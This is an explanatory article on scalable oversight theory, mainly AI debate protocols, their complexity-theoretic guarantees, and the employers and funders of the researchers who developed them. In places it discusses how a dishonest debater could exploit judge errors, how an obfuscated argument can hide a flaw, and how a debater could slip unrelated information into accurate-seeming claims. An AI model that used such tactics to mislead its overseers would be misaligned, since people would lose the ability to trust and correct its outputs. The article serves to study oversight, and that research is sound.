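# Theoretical scalable oversight inside AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute

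## The oversight problem, the debate protocol and the question of placement

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how to give an AI system correct feedback when the person giving it could not check the system's work unaided. It is needed because of how developers train current systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training adjusts the model towards whatever earned high ratings, which works as long as the ratings are right.

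Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that AI progress keeps bringing harder tasks within reach of the models, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to shared code) that runs to several thousand lines. A human reviewer will miss some of the bugs. If she approves the change anyway, the model is rewarded for code that contains them, and over many such rounds training favours code that passes her review, whether or not it works.

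Leike suggested having a second model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through such an exchange. The reviewing model claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. A human can then look up the version number and decide who is right, without having read the pull request.

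### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The theory of scalable oversight takes its vocabulary from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A prover argues for a claim, and a weaker verifier checks the argument. The standard example is a logical formula with, say, 300 true-or-false variables. There are 2^300 ways to fill them in, too many to try, but if a prover supplies an assignment that makes the formula true, the verifier can confirm it almost at once. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a verifier can check in polynomial time, given the right hint.

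Now suppose the formula has no satisfying assignment. Nobody knows a short hint that would prove this in general, so a lone prover is stuck. A second, hostile prover becomes useful at roughly this point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a protocol can query but not look inside. They treat a set of natural-language instructions as a computer program, and each question to a person as one query to the oracle. They can then count how often the protocol has to ask a person without needing a theory of how people judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the person as the verifier, who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check wrongly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

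### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the protocol from which most of this theory descends. All three worked at OpenAI. The rules are short:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
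5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that it expects will change the judge's mind. Neither side lists every consideration about every possible destination.

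The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies to counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, but that path can stand in for the rest because the opponent picked it. Bob wants to win, so he attacks Alice's case where he thinks it is weakest. If it holds there, it would presumably have held elsewhere. For the same reason, a debater loses if one point is refuted, however many good points they also made, or if they abandon an argument for a new one. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end.

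All of this depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not claim to have proved it, and they considered whether it holds in a given setting to be an empirical question.

### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. Alice tries to make H output "true", and Bob tries to make it output "false". If H answers a question q by itself, it can handle problems in P. If one model supplies a hint x for H to check, the condition is ∃x H(q, x) ("there is an x such that H accepts"), which gives NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier and,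 as far as anyone knows, gives a harder class of problems. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can correctly answer any question that a computer could settle with modest memory, even if the computer would take an astronomical amount of time.

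Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can manage this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The true answer is 6, but Alice says 7. The rules require her to split her count, so she claims 4 primes from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second count, which should be 2. Alice splits it into 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15, and she claims 1 prime in the pair 12 and 13 and 1 in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice has to call one of the two numbers prime and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. Because her total was false, at least one of her counts had to be false at every split, and the judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Sixteen numbers took four splits, and the roughly 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take a hundred.

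Irving and colleagues added an interpretation to existing mathematics, with the judge as a human supervisor and the provers as models in training. Their proof is two sentences long and cites a textbook theorem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the study of such contests between unbounded provers to work by Chandra and others in 1981. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE, but it gave them hope that the feedback signal need not be the bottleneck.

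### The assumptions

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, even an honest Alice has to know the true count before she makes her first claim, and the best known method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as the square root of the range. For 100-digit binary numbers that is around 10^15 steps, which is feasible, though it takes a lot of computation. For 400 digits it is around 10^60. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) objected that the 2018 framework assumed an honest strategy that could simulate an exponential number of steps, which a real model cannot do. A related problem is that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues addressed this by having one model play both parts.

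The theorem also assigns Alice to argue "yes" and Bob to argue "no", so one debater always defends the right answer. The training game has no such rule. Both debaters may open with the same answer, which Irving and colleagues counted as an advantage because nobody has to lie. But if both open with the same wrong answer, nobody is defending the right one, and only the incentive to win can correct the error. A debater who switched to the truth should win if the central claim holds, but training still has to find that switch.

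The theorem assumes a judge who never errs. In the conference slides for the doubly-efficient paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the 2018 model leaves out the noise and cost of human judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises a more basic concern. Oversight protocols break a hard task into pieces and assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but even then experts disagree about some pieces of real research, such as how much weight to give an experiment. The pull-request debate ended well because it came down to a version number, which can be looked up, but many disputes don't come down to a fact that is so easy to check.

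*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a university group, questions whether the theorem addresses the right problem. Debate is a way of training models, but the theory analyses a game whose judge both players already know. Even if the truthful side has a winning strategy, a learner may not find it. The paper models the debaters as learners who must discover the judge's standards from its verdicts, and constructs cases in which adversarial debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also greatly increase the number of mistakes. In some of the paper's examples, a learner with a perfect judge need make only d mistakes in total, but k wrong verdicts raise that number to the order of d times k. In ordinary online learning, the corresponding number is about k, plus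 smaller terms. Nobody has shown that debates between language models resemble these constructed cases. Still, the cases show that training may not produce honesty even when honesty wins under perfect play, which is all the 2018 theorem covers.

### Theory and experiment

Theoretical work in this field proves guarantees under stated assumptions, while experimental work measures what particular debaters and judges do. The 2018 paper included both the theorem and a small experiment in which debate helped a weak image classifier. Even a correct theorem may rest on assumptions that no real system meets, and success with today's models may reveal little about stronger ones.

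Irving gives this second failure as his reason for doing theory. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI companies study future AI by training models as close to it as they can, but that none of those models is superintelligent. Theorists can at least model a superintelligent debater mathematically and ask whether a protocol would cope with it. Irving also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. Theoretical work does not always identify problems before experiments do. An experiment with human debaters revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

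### Placement and independence

The kind of institution that employs these researchers (their placement) might matter for several reasons, and the word "independence" runs them together. It has at least four senses:

- Choice of questions: whether researchers can work on what they think important, even if it is of no near-term use to their employer.
- Freedom to publish unwelcome results, such as a proof that a method in commercial use cannot be made safe.
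- Source of money: who pays, and whether the payer has a stake in the answer.
- Access to models: whether a team can study the most capable systems without needing a company's goodwill.

A team can have one of these and lack another. One example is Resolution, whose founders discuss all four. Irving co-founded the nonprofit in 2026 with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) and from the research group Timaeus. Their launch post gives two reasons for not joining an AI company. They wanted to avoid a "pull to uniformity" in choosing research topics, and if they found only obstacles to alignment, they wanted to be free to say so loudly ("We might need to yell"). So the organisation can, at least on paper, choose its own questions and publish freely. But it depends on funders for the $100–150 million it set out to raise, and the founders concede that companies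 may be unwilling or unable to share their best models with outsiders. A theorist inside one of those companies has the models close at hand, but the employer can redirect the work.

Government funding does not settle the question of placement either. When UK AISI announced more than £15 million for outside alignment research, Irving, then its chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that the partners included industry, venture capitalists, other governments and philanthropists.

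Access to frontier models matters more for theory now than it did in 2018. A theorem can be proved without one, but Resolution's founders plan to automate much of their mathematics with frontier models, and a theory group without access would then be slower.

The claim at issue has two parts. The historical part is that people employed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI developed most of the theory of scalable oversight, above all the theory of debate, and that few new independent organisations took it up before 2026. The causal part is that this placement affected which problems they worked on and how independent the work was. Three landmark papers fit the historical part. The 2018 paper came entirely from OpenAI, the 2023 paper came entirely from Google DeepMind, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) came largely from UK AISI.

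None of that establishes the causal claim, and a good rival explanation is that a few individuals set the direction wherever they worked. Irving is an author of the 2018 and 2023 papers and of the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, which lists him at Resolution for work he did at UK AISI. He credits people and ideas for the origin of debate. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he said it came from thinking and talking with Paul Christiano about amplification, Christiano's scheme for splitting a hard question into easier subquestions. He was prompted by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which convinced him that search and zero-sum games were powerful enough to build a safety method on.

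Yet the same history can also support the case for placement. Irving and Christiano were both at OpenAI, and AlphaGo came out of a company laboratory, although it was described publicly in *Nature*. Employers bring people together, but people also choose employers who will let them do what they already wanted to do.

Job changes offer the best chance of telling the two explanations apart. If individuals set the direction, a researcher's questions should move with the researcher, and the old employer's interest should fade. If placement sets it, the questions should change with the job. Irving's move to government in April 2024 gives some support to both. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explained that policy motivated his technical work there and that he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. This was a real change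 of subject, which fits the placement explanation. But a year later the institute's researchers published a safety case built on debate, which fits the explanation based on individuals.

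## Who wrote the theory and who employed them, 2018 to 2026

Research papers list their authors' employers and often their funders, so readers can check the claim that people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI wrote most of the theory of scalable oversight. The claim holds up well for debate through the end of 2025, but not for debate in 2026 or for prover-verifier games, which came out of universities.

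### Debate theory up to 2025

The next theoretical step after the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues also came from OpenAI, where Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked. In 2020 they posted write-ups online instead of publishing a formal paper. They added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that can't see how the debate has gone since. They also described the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later credited cross-examination with extending the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a verifier can check in exponential time.

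Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and Irving, all then at Google DeepMind, published the paper on doubly-efficient debate in November 2023. The same three released the first version of prover-estimator debate in June 2025, by which time Irving was at UK AISI. The four main works on debate theory from 2018 to 2025 had six authors in total: these three, Christiano, Barnes and Dario Amodei.

Researchers in the field give much the same history. In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that earlier theory on the design of debate protocols consisted "primarily" of the 2018 and 2023 papers. They wrote one of those papers themselves, so their account is not neutral. But Chen, Kalai and Xi had no part in any of this work, and their survey of safety research on debate in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites five items. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or UK AISI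 contributed to all five.

One exception is *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a game-theoretic model of debate by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, who were working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another is *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan, largely from Google and Princeton. It is about how debaters could learn to play well when there are far too many possible arguments to list. It models debate as a repeated game between the same two players, with fixed payoffs for each pair of strategies. The players can't see the whole table of payoffs, but they can use an optimisation routine to search it. The paper gives efficient strategies with "no regret", meaning that over many rounds a player does almost as well as if it had known the best fixed strategy from the start. If both players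 learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Lechner and colleagues point out that this model never requires the debaters to learn the judge's standards and assumes that the answer at equilibrium is correct. They name only one other paper as comparably close to their work on learning, *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), and Hazan is an author of that one too.

### Prover-verifier games started in a university

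Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse introduced prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. Other academic groups worked on related ideas. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues at the Zuse Institute Berlin used competing provers to make image classifiers' decisions interpretable (2022). Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, proposed models that learn to prove their own answers correct (2024). Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, at Oxford, studied interactive proofs between neural networks (2025).

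In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published a mainly experimental paper that used a prover-verifier game to make a language model's solutions easier to check. Prover-verifier games thus spread from universities to a company, while debate had started in a company and reached universities later.

Even debate borrowed heavily from academic work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind took "doubly efficient" protocols from research on delegating computation, in which a customer with a weak computer wants to confirm that a powerful, untrusted server did a job correctly. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum had introduced these protocols. In 2026 Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, co-wrote two papers that apply the approach to AI oversight without a second debater.

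Anthropic's part looks mainly experimental. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, co-founded the company in 2021, and its researchers have contributed to well-known experiments, including Akbir Khan and colleagues' 2024 study of debates between persuasive language models. None of the theoretical works listed below came from Anthropic, though it hired people who could have written such papers. Anil and Grosse both later worked there, but their best-known publications from the company are on other subjects, such as jailbreaks that use very long prompts and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data.

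### The new authors of 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) bounds how much of a debate's transcript the judge has to read. Two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind and two at UK AISI. The others were Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, who in the 1990s had helped prove a central theorem on checking proofs.

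After that, most of the authors were new to the subject. Chen, Kalai and Xi, all at MIT, published their alternative to debate in July. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* in September. It showed that a debater can win with claims accurate enough to pass the judge's checks while slightly biasing them to convey information unrelated to the question. In the autumn, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), reduced the verifier's work in the MIT approach. The team came from MIT, the Technion in Israel and Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems.

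*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a new debate protocol. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun were at the University of Texas at Austin, and Lijie Chen was at Berkeley. Brown-Cohen was the only author from Google DeepMind, and Irving was not involved. The three academics had come to the problem by finding an error in the main theorem of the June 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate. They repaired it and joined the original authors on the corrected version of July 2026. The uncorrected theorem had been public for about thirteen months, which is a good argument for having more people outside the original group read this work closely, although it doesn't show that the original authors' employer contributed to the mistake.

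The newcomers also brought different questions. Lechner and colleagues, who work mostly at Canadian institutions, complained that debate theory neglects learning. If companies steered theory towards their own needs, one might instead expect company theorists to have worked hardest on training, since their employers train models.

One of their examples shows why this matters. A proposer has to discover which of two labels the judge considers correct and which of two supporting statements the judge finds decisive. A responder tries to refute each proposal. If training penalises the responder for every round it loses, then in the worst case all of its strategies score equally badly, and nothing stops it from giving replies that let false proposals stand. With probability one in four, the proposer opens with a wrong label that goes unrefuted, and it has no reason to change. The expected number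 of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4. If training instead penalises the responder only for losing rounds it could have won, the responder has to challenge every weak proposal, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long training goes on.

This is only weak evidence against the simple view that companies pull theory towards practice. The 2023 paper from Google DeepMind does include a short account of how its protocol would fit into training, and Piliouras specialised in learning in games before he joined the company. The analysis of learning may also have come later simply because it was harder.

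### The table and the counts

The table below covers works with theoretical results about debate, prover-verifier games, or proof systems that could replace debate. It draws on the papers that researchers in the field cite as their theoretical predecessors. It leaves out safety cases, models of conversation between a person and a single AI system, complexity theory written before anyone applied it to AI oversight, and mainly experimental papers such as Kirchner's. It includes only the first of the two papers by Hazan and his co-authors. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate appears once, with the date of the first preprint and the authors' employers at that time. A dash means that the table lists no outside funder, though there may have been one. Where every author worked for a company, the company presumably paid for the work.

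| Date | Work | Authors' employers | Named funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues: debate | OpenAI | – |
| 2019 | Kovařík and Carey: truth-telling in debate | University of Oxford | – |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano: cross-examination, obfuscated arguments | OpenAI | – |
| 2021 | Anil and colleagues: prover-verifier games | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | – |
| 2022 | Wäldchen and colleagues: interpretable classifiers | Zuse Institute Berlin | – |
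| Nov 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: doubly-efficient debate | Google DeepMind | – |
| Dec 2023 | *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*: learning in debate games | Largely Google and Princeton | – |
| 2024 | Amit and colleagues: self-proving models | Mostly UC Berkeley | – |
| 2025 | Hammond and Adam-Day: neural interactive proofs | University of Oxford | – |
| June 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: prover-estimator debate | Google DeepMind, UK AISI | – |
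| Feb 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: cost of judging a debate | Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Haifa, Rutgers | – |
| July 2026 | Chen and colleagues: single-prover proofs | MIT | UK AISI's Alignment Project; Akamai fellowship (Xi) |
| Sept 2026 | Holland and colleagues: hidden aims in honest debate | CSIRO | – |
| Oct 2026 | Li and colleagues: sensitivity-based debate | UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Coefficient Giving (Li); US National Science Foundation institute (Xun) |
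| Autumn 2026 | Guan and colleagues: rewindable proofs | MIT, Technion, Succinct | US National Science Foundation; UK AISI's Alignment Project; ARIA (Rothblum, in part) |
| Nov 2026 | Lechner and colleagues: learning through debate | Vector Institute, McMaster, York University (Toronto), CORAL | Canada's NSERC; ARIA and Coefficient Giving (Pathak); Vector fellowship (Lechner) |

Sorted by whether the authors worked at one of the organisations in the usual account, the sixteen works come out like this ("Google" includes Google DeepMind):

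| Authors | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All at OpenAI, Google or UK AISI | 4 | 0 |
| Some at OpenAI, Google or UK AISI | 1 | 2 |
| None at OpenAI, Google or UK AISI | 5 | 4 |

The nine works in the bottom row came mostly from universities, with some from public research institutes.

Half of the ten works from before 2026 had no author at OpenAI, Google or UK AISI, so the usual account seems weak for the theory as a whole. It fits the work on debate better. Five of the six debate works had at least one author at these organisations, and four of the five outside works are about prover-verifier games or single-prover proofs. The list is less complete for the years before 2026 than for 2026 itself, so the proportion for debate could be too high. Four overlooked debate papers from elsewhere would bring it down to half.

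The same unevenness makes the totals, ten works from 2018 to 2025 and six in 2026, an unreliable guide to whether output rose. The evidence of a change in who writes the theory is more reliable. The six works of 2026 have 21 different authors, and only four of them (Brown-Cohen, Piliouras, Irving and Simon Marshall) were at Google DeepMind or UK AISI.

Employers were much more varied in 2026 than before, but the funding column shows that the funders overlapped a good deal. One of the 2026 works had authors employed by UK AISI, and the institute's grant programme funded two more, so it had a part in half of them. Both of the papers it funded cite its view that a proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, though by employer alone they would count as purely academic. The other money for the university work comes partly from ordinary science agencies and partly from two funders with a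 particular interest in AI risk: ARIA, a British government research agency, and Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Lechner and colleagues also had free access to OpenAI's models through a programme for academics.

### Following the people

Irving worked at Google Brain, partly on neural networks that prove mathematical theorems, before he went to OpenAI. He moved to DeepMind in 2019 and to UK AISI in April 2024. OpenAI, DeepMind and UK AISI, his last three employers up to 2025, have each produced at least one work on debate theory with him as an author. This would be expected if he took the subject with him when he changed jobs.

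OpenAI's record after he left fits this too. Barnes and Christiano continued the work in 2020, but Christiano left in early 2021 and Barnes left later. The table has no work from OpenAI after 2020. The company kept running experiments on oversight, but nobody there seems to have replaced the three people who had cared most about debate theory.

At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras stayed when Irving left, and both co-wrote the papers of June 2025 and February 2026. By October 2026 Brown-Cohen was publishing on debate without Irving. The work did not depend on Irving alone, and the company kept paying for it for at least two and a half years after he, its best-known advocate, had left. It is hard to tell whether the company or the researchers deserve the credit, because Google DeepMind clearly let the work continue, but the two researchers who continued it were already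 doing it. A better test would be whether the company hired new theorists to work on debate after 2024, and none appears among the authors in the table.

The researchers' backgrounds seem to explain some of the theory's content. Brown-Cohen came from complexity theory, and Piliouras had been a game theory professor in Singapore. The papers they wrote with Irving combine the two fields. Christiano was developing amplification, the scheme that led to debate, in blog posts as a doctoral student at Berkeley before he joined OpenAI, so the company didn't assign him the problem, though it did bring him together with Irving.

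Christiano next founded the Alignment Research Center, in 2021, a nonprofit where he could set the agenda himself, but he did not work on debate there. This counts against the view that company employment held the subject back.

### What independent organisations did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with a problem close to scalable oversight. Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), is about how to train a model to tell people what it knows even when they can't check its answers. Unlike debate, this involves no second model that can object. ARC's theorists then turned to heuristic arguments, an attempt to give precise rules for reasoning about a neural network's behaviour when a full proof isn't feasible. Meanwhile, Barnes built a team at ARC that tested models for dangerous capabilities, which became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023. Of the two people who had described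 obfuscated arguments, one had therefore moved to a different kind of alignment theory and the other to evaluation, and for several years no independent organisation focused on the problem.

Andreas Stuhlmüller had earlier founded Ought, a nonprofit, to study factored cognition, the idea that many people can answer a hard question together if each of them works on a small part without seeing the whole. Ought tested the idea with human participants. A debate judge has to do something similar. Ought then shifted its focus to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to search and summarise scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

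Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should supervise the steps of a model's reasoning instead of its final results, and they saw Elicit as a place to do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proved the theorems at Google DeepMind, describe their protocols as strongly connected to this idea and cite the 2022 post, so Ought did influence the theory.

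The small organisations founded from 2023 to 2025 mostly worked on other subjects. Timaeus, founded in 2023, applied a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to how neural networks develop during training. Modulo Research, a small British company, worked on scalable oversight, but it built datasets of flawed solutions for experiments rather than developing theory. The first author in the table from a small independent group is Vinayak Pathak of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), who co-wrote the November 2026 paper on learning. This evidence supports the claim that few new independent organisations took up the theory before 2026, and possibly none did.

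The reason is less clear. Independent groups did plenty of theory in these years, so a lack of mathematicians or money can't be the whole explanation. The founders may have thought other problems were more promising, and after 2020 they had grounds to, because the obfuscated arguments problem was unsolved and looked serious. Barnes and Christiano knew this especially well.

### What a count of papers cannot show

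OpenAI produced two of the sixteen works, but its share of the theory is much larger when measured by influence. All six works from 2026 cite the 2018 paper, including the two from MIT that set out to do without debate. The 2020 write-ups never became a formal paper, but they described the obfuscated arguments problem, which prover-estimator debate was designed to address five years later.

The affiliations listed on papers can also mislead. The corrected version of the prover-estimator debate paper lists Irving at Resolution, so a count based on its title page would attribute government-funded research to an independent nonprofit.

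It is even harder to tell whether employers influenced the work, because six people are too few to separate an employer's effect from the preferences of the people it hired. A list of publications also omits projects that managers turned down and results that stayed inside a company, and an employer's influence could well be strongest in those cases.

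## Doubly-efficient debate and the demand that proofs relativize

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras at Google DeepMind replaced the 2018 debate theorem's debaters, which had unlimited computing power, with debaters that a real model might be able to imitate.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the older theory permits debates that an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. A real model defending the truth would lose such debates. Limits on computing power may also hurt one side more than the other. A lie that takes a minute to invent might take a century to refute, and the 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes debaters have unlimited time.

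The 2023 model deliberately sets unequal limits on the debaters' computation. The honest debater must win in polynomial time, with little more work than it would need to solve the problem on its own. The dishonest debater has unlimited computation. The judge must do far less work than the honest debater.

In the formal definition, Alice argues "yes" and Bob argues "no". If the right answer is "yes", Alice's prescribed strategy must make the judge output "yes" with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is "no", Bob's prescribed strategy must keep that probability at or below s, whatever Alice does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. In 2018, researchers only hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The new definition requires this of a protocol, and the theorems show that some protocols meet the requirement for tasks that people could check step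 by step.

### How human judgement enters

One such task is drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and people have to decide what a clause means. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. The legislators who passed the laws did not realise how much power they were giving him. Expert lawyers could look for such phrases by reading every line of a model's draft, but that would be very expensive for one training example.

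The theory counts human judgements, which it models as queries to an oracle. A task is a program that takes T steps, and an instruction such as "leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw" is one of these queries.

Debaters and judges use the oracle differently. A debater predicts what a person would answer, based on what it learned in training, and it may lie about its prediction. The judge asks an actual person. Only the judge's queries count as human effort, so a debater can make as many predictions as its computing power allows.

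This assumes that models can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

During training, two models play the game against each other and people settle their disputes. After deployment, the models still debate, but without people, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

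### Finding and checking one step

The basic protocol for exact judgement, where the same question always gets the same answer, has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole execution of the program, including her prediction for every question that calls for human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

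If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her lines must fail to follow from the lines it uses, because a run of correct steps ends in the correct answer. An honest Bob can find that line by running the program himself. If all her lines are right, a dishonest Bob has no error to find, however much computing power he has. The judge only needs to know whether the disputed line follows from the earlier lines, not whether those lines are true.

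This protocol uses cross-examination and lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, credits cross-examination to a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination. It works by halving, like the prime-counting game. Alice states what the program's memory contained halfway through the run, and Bob says which half contains the error. They keep halving until one step is left. The judge has to read every midpoint state that Alice gave, each as large as the program's memory.

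The table gives the bounds from the paper's main theorems. S is the amount of memory the program uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the program is to small changes in people's answers. O(f) means "at most a constant times f", so O(1) means at most a fixed number, whatever the size of the task.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
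|---|---|---|---|
| Exact judgement, halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Exact judgement, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy judgement, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

With exact judgement, the honest side always wins. Similar bounds hold when Alice has to propose a solution, such as a research plan with a justification, and then defend it. In that case T is the time needed to check the proposal. The theorem does not cover the time Alice spends finding the proposal, which could be the hardest part.

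### An argument of 1,000 steps

Suppose a written argument has 1,000 steps. Step 637 is false, and every other step follows from the steps it cites. Without the protocol, a reader who starts at the top must judge 637 steps to find the error, and she would have to judge all 1,000 to approve a sound argument of the same length. Checking ten steps chosen at random takes less work but has only a 1% chance of including the false one.

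Under the protocol, Bob checks all 1,000 steps and names step 637, and the judge makes one judgement. If each step takes five minutes to judge, the human work falls from about 83 hours to five minutes. The judge would still make only one judgement if the argument had a million steps.

The judge also has to do a little work to find the step Bob named and read the relevant lines. For arguments in which each step is a simple logic gate with two inputs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found in 2026 that the judge has to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For 1,000 gates that is about 13 bits, of which ten give the location Bob named and three give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates it is about 23 bits.

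With so few judgements, a single mistake can decide the debate, and a dishonest Bob chooses which step the judge sees. Suppose Alice's argument is sound, but people wrongly reject one step in a thousand on average. If these errors are independent, a 1,000-step argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one step that people would wrongly reject, and Bob can win by pointing to it.

The model defines the right answer as whatever follows from the oracle's answers, so the oracle can't be systematically wrong. The theorem guarantees the verdict people would have reached by checking every step, even if they would have made errors. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

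### Noisy judgement

The paper's main theorem also allows for disagreement among people by treating an answer as the response of a randomly chosen person. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes". The debaters then draw "yes" with that probability and continue. To make the draw, each contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the answer. As long as one debater picks their number at random, the other can't rig the draw. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people on that one question.

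Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Alice could shift every probability by about 1/T, which is too little for the poll to detect, but over T steps these shifts could add up to a different final answer. The theorem therefore covers only programs that are not too sensitive to small shifts. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the oracle's answers by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times δ.

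For example, suppose 1,000 people are certain to say "no" to a question, and each person's chance of saying "yes" then rises to 0.1%. The average share of "yes" answers rises by 0.1 percentage points. But if the program computes whether an odd number of people said "yes" (the XOR of their answers), the probability that it outputs "yes" rises from 0 to about 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless when one person's error can reverse it.

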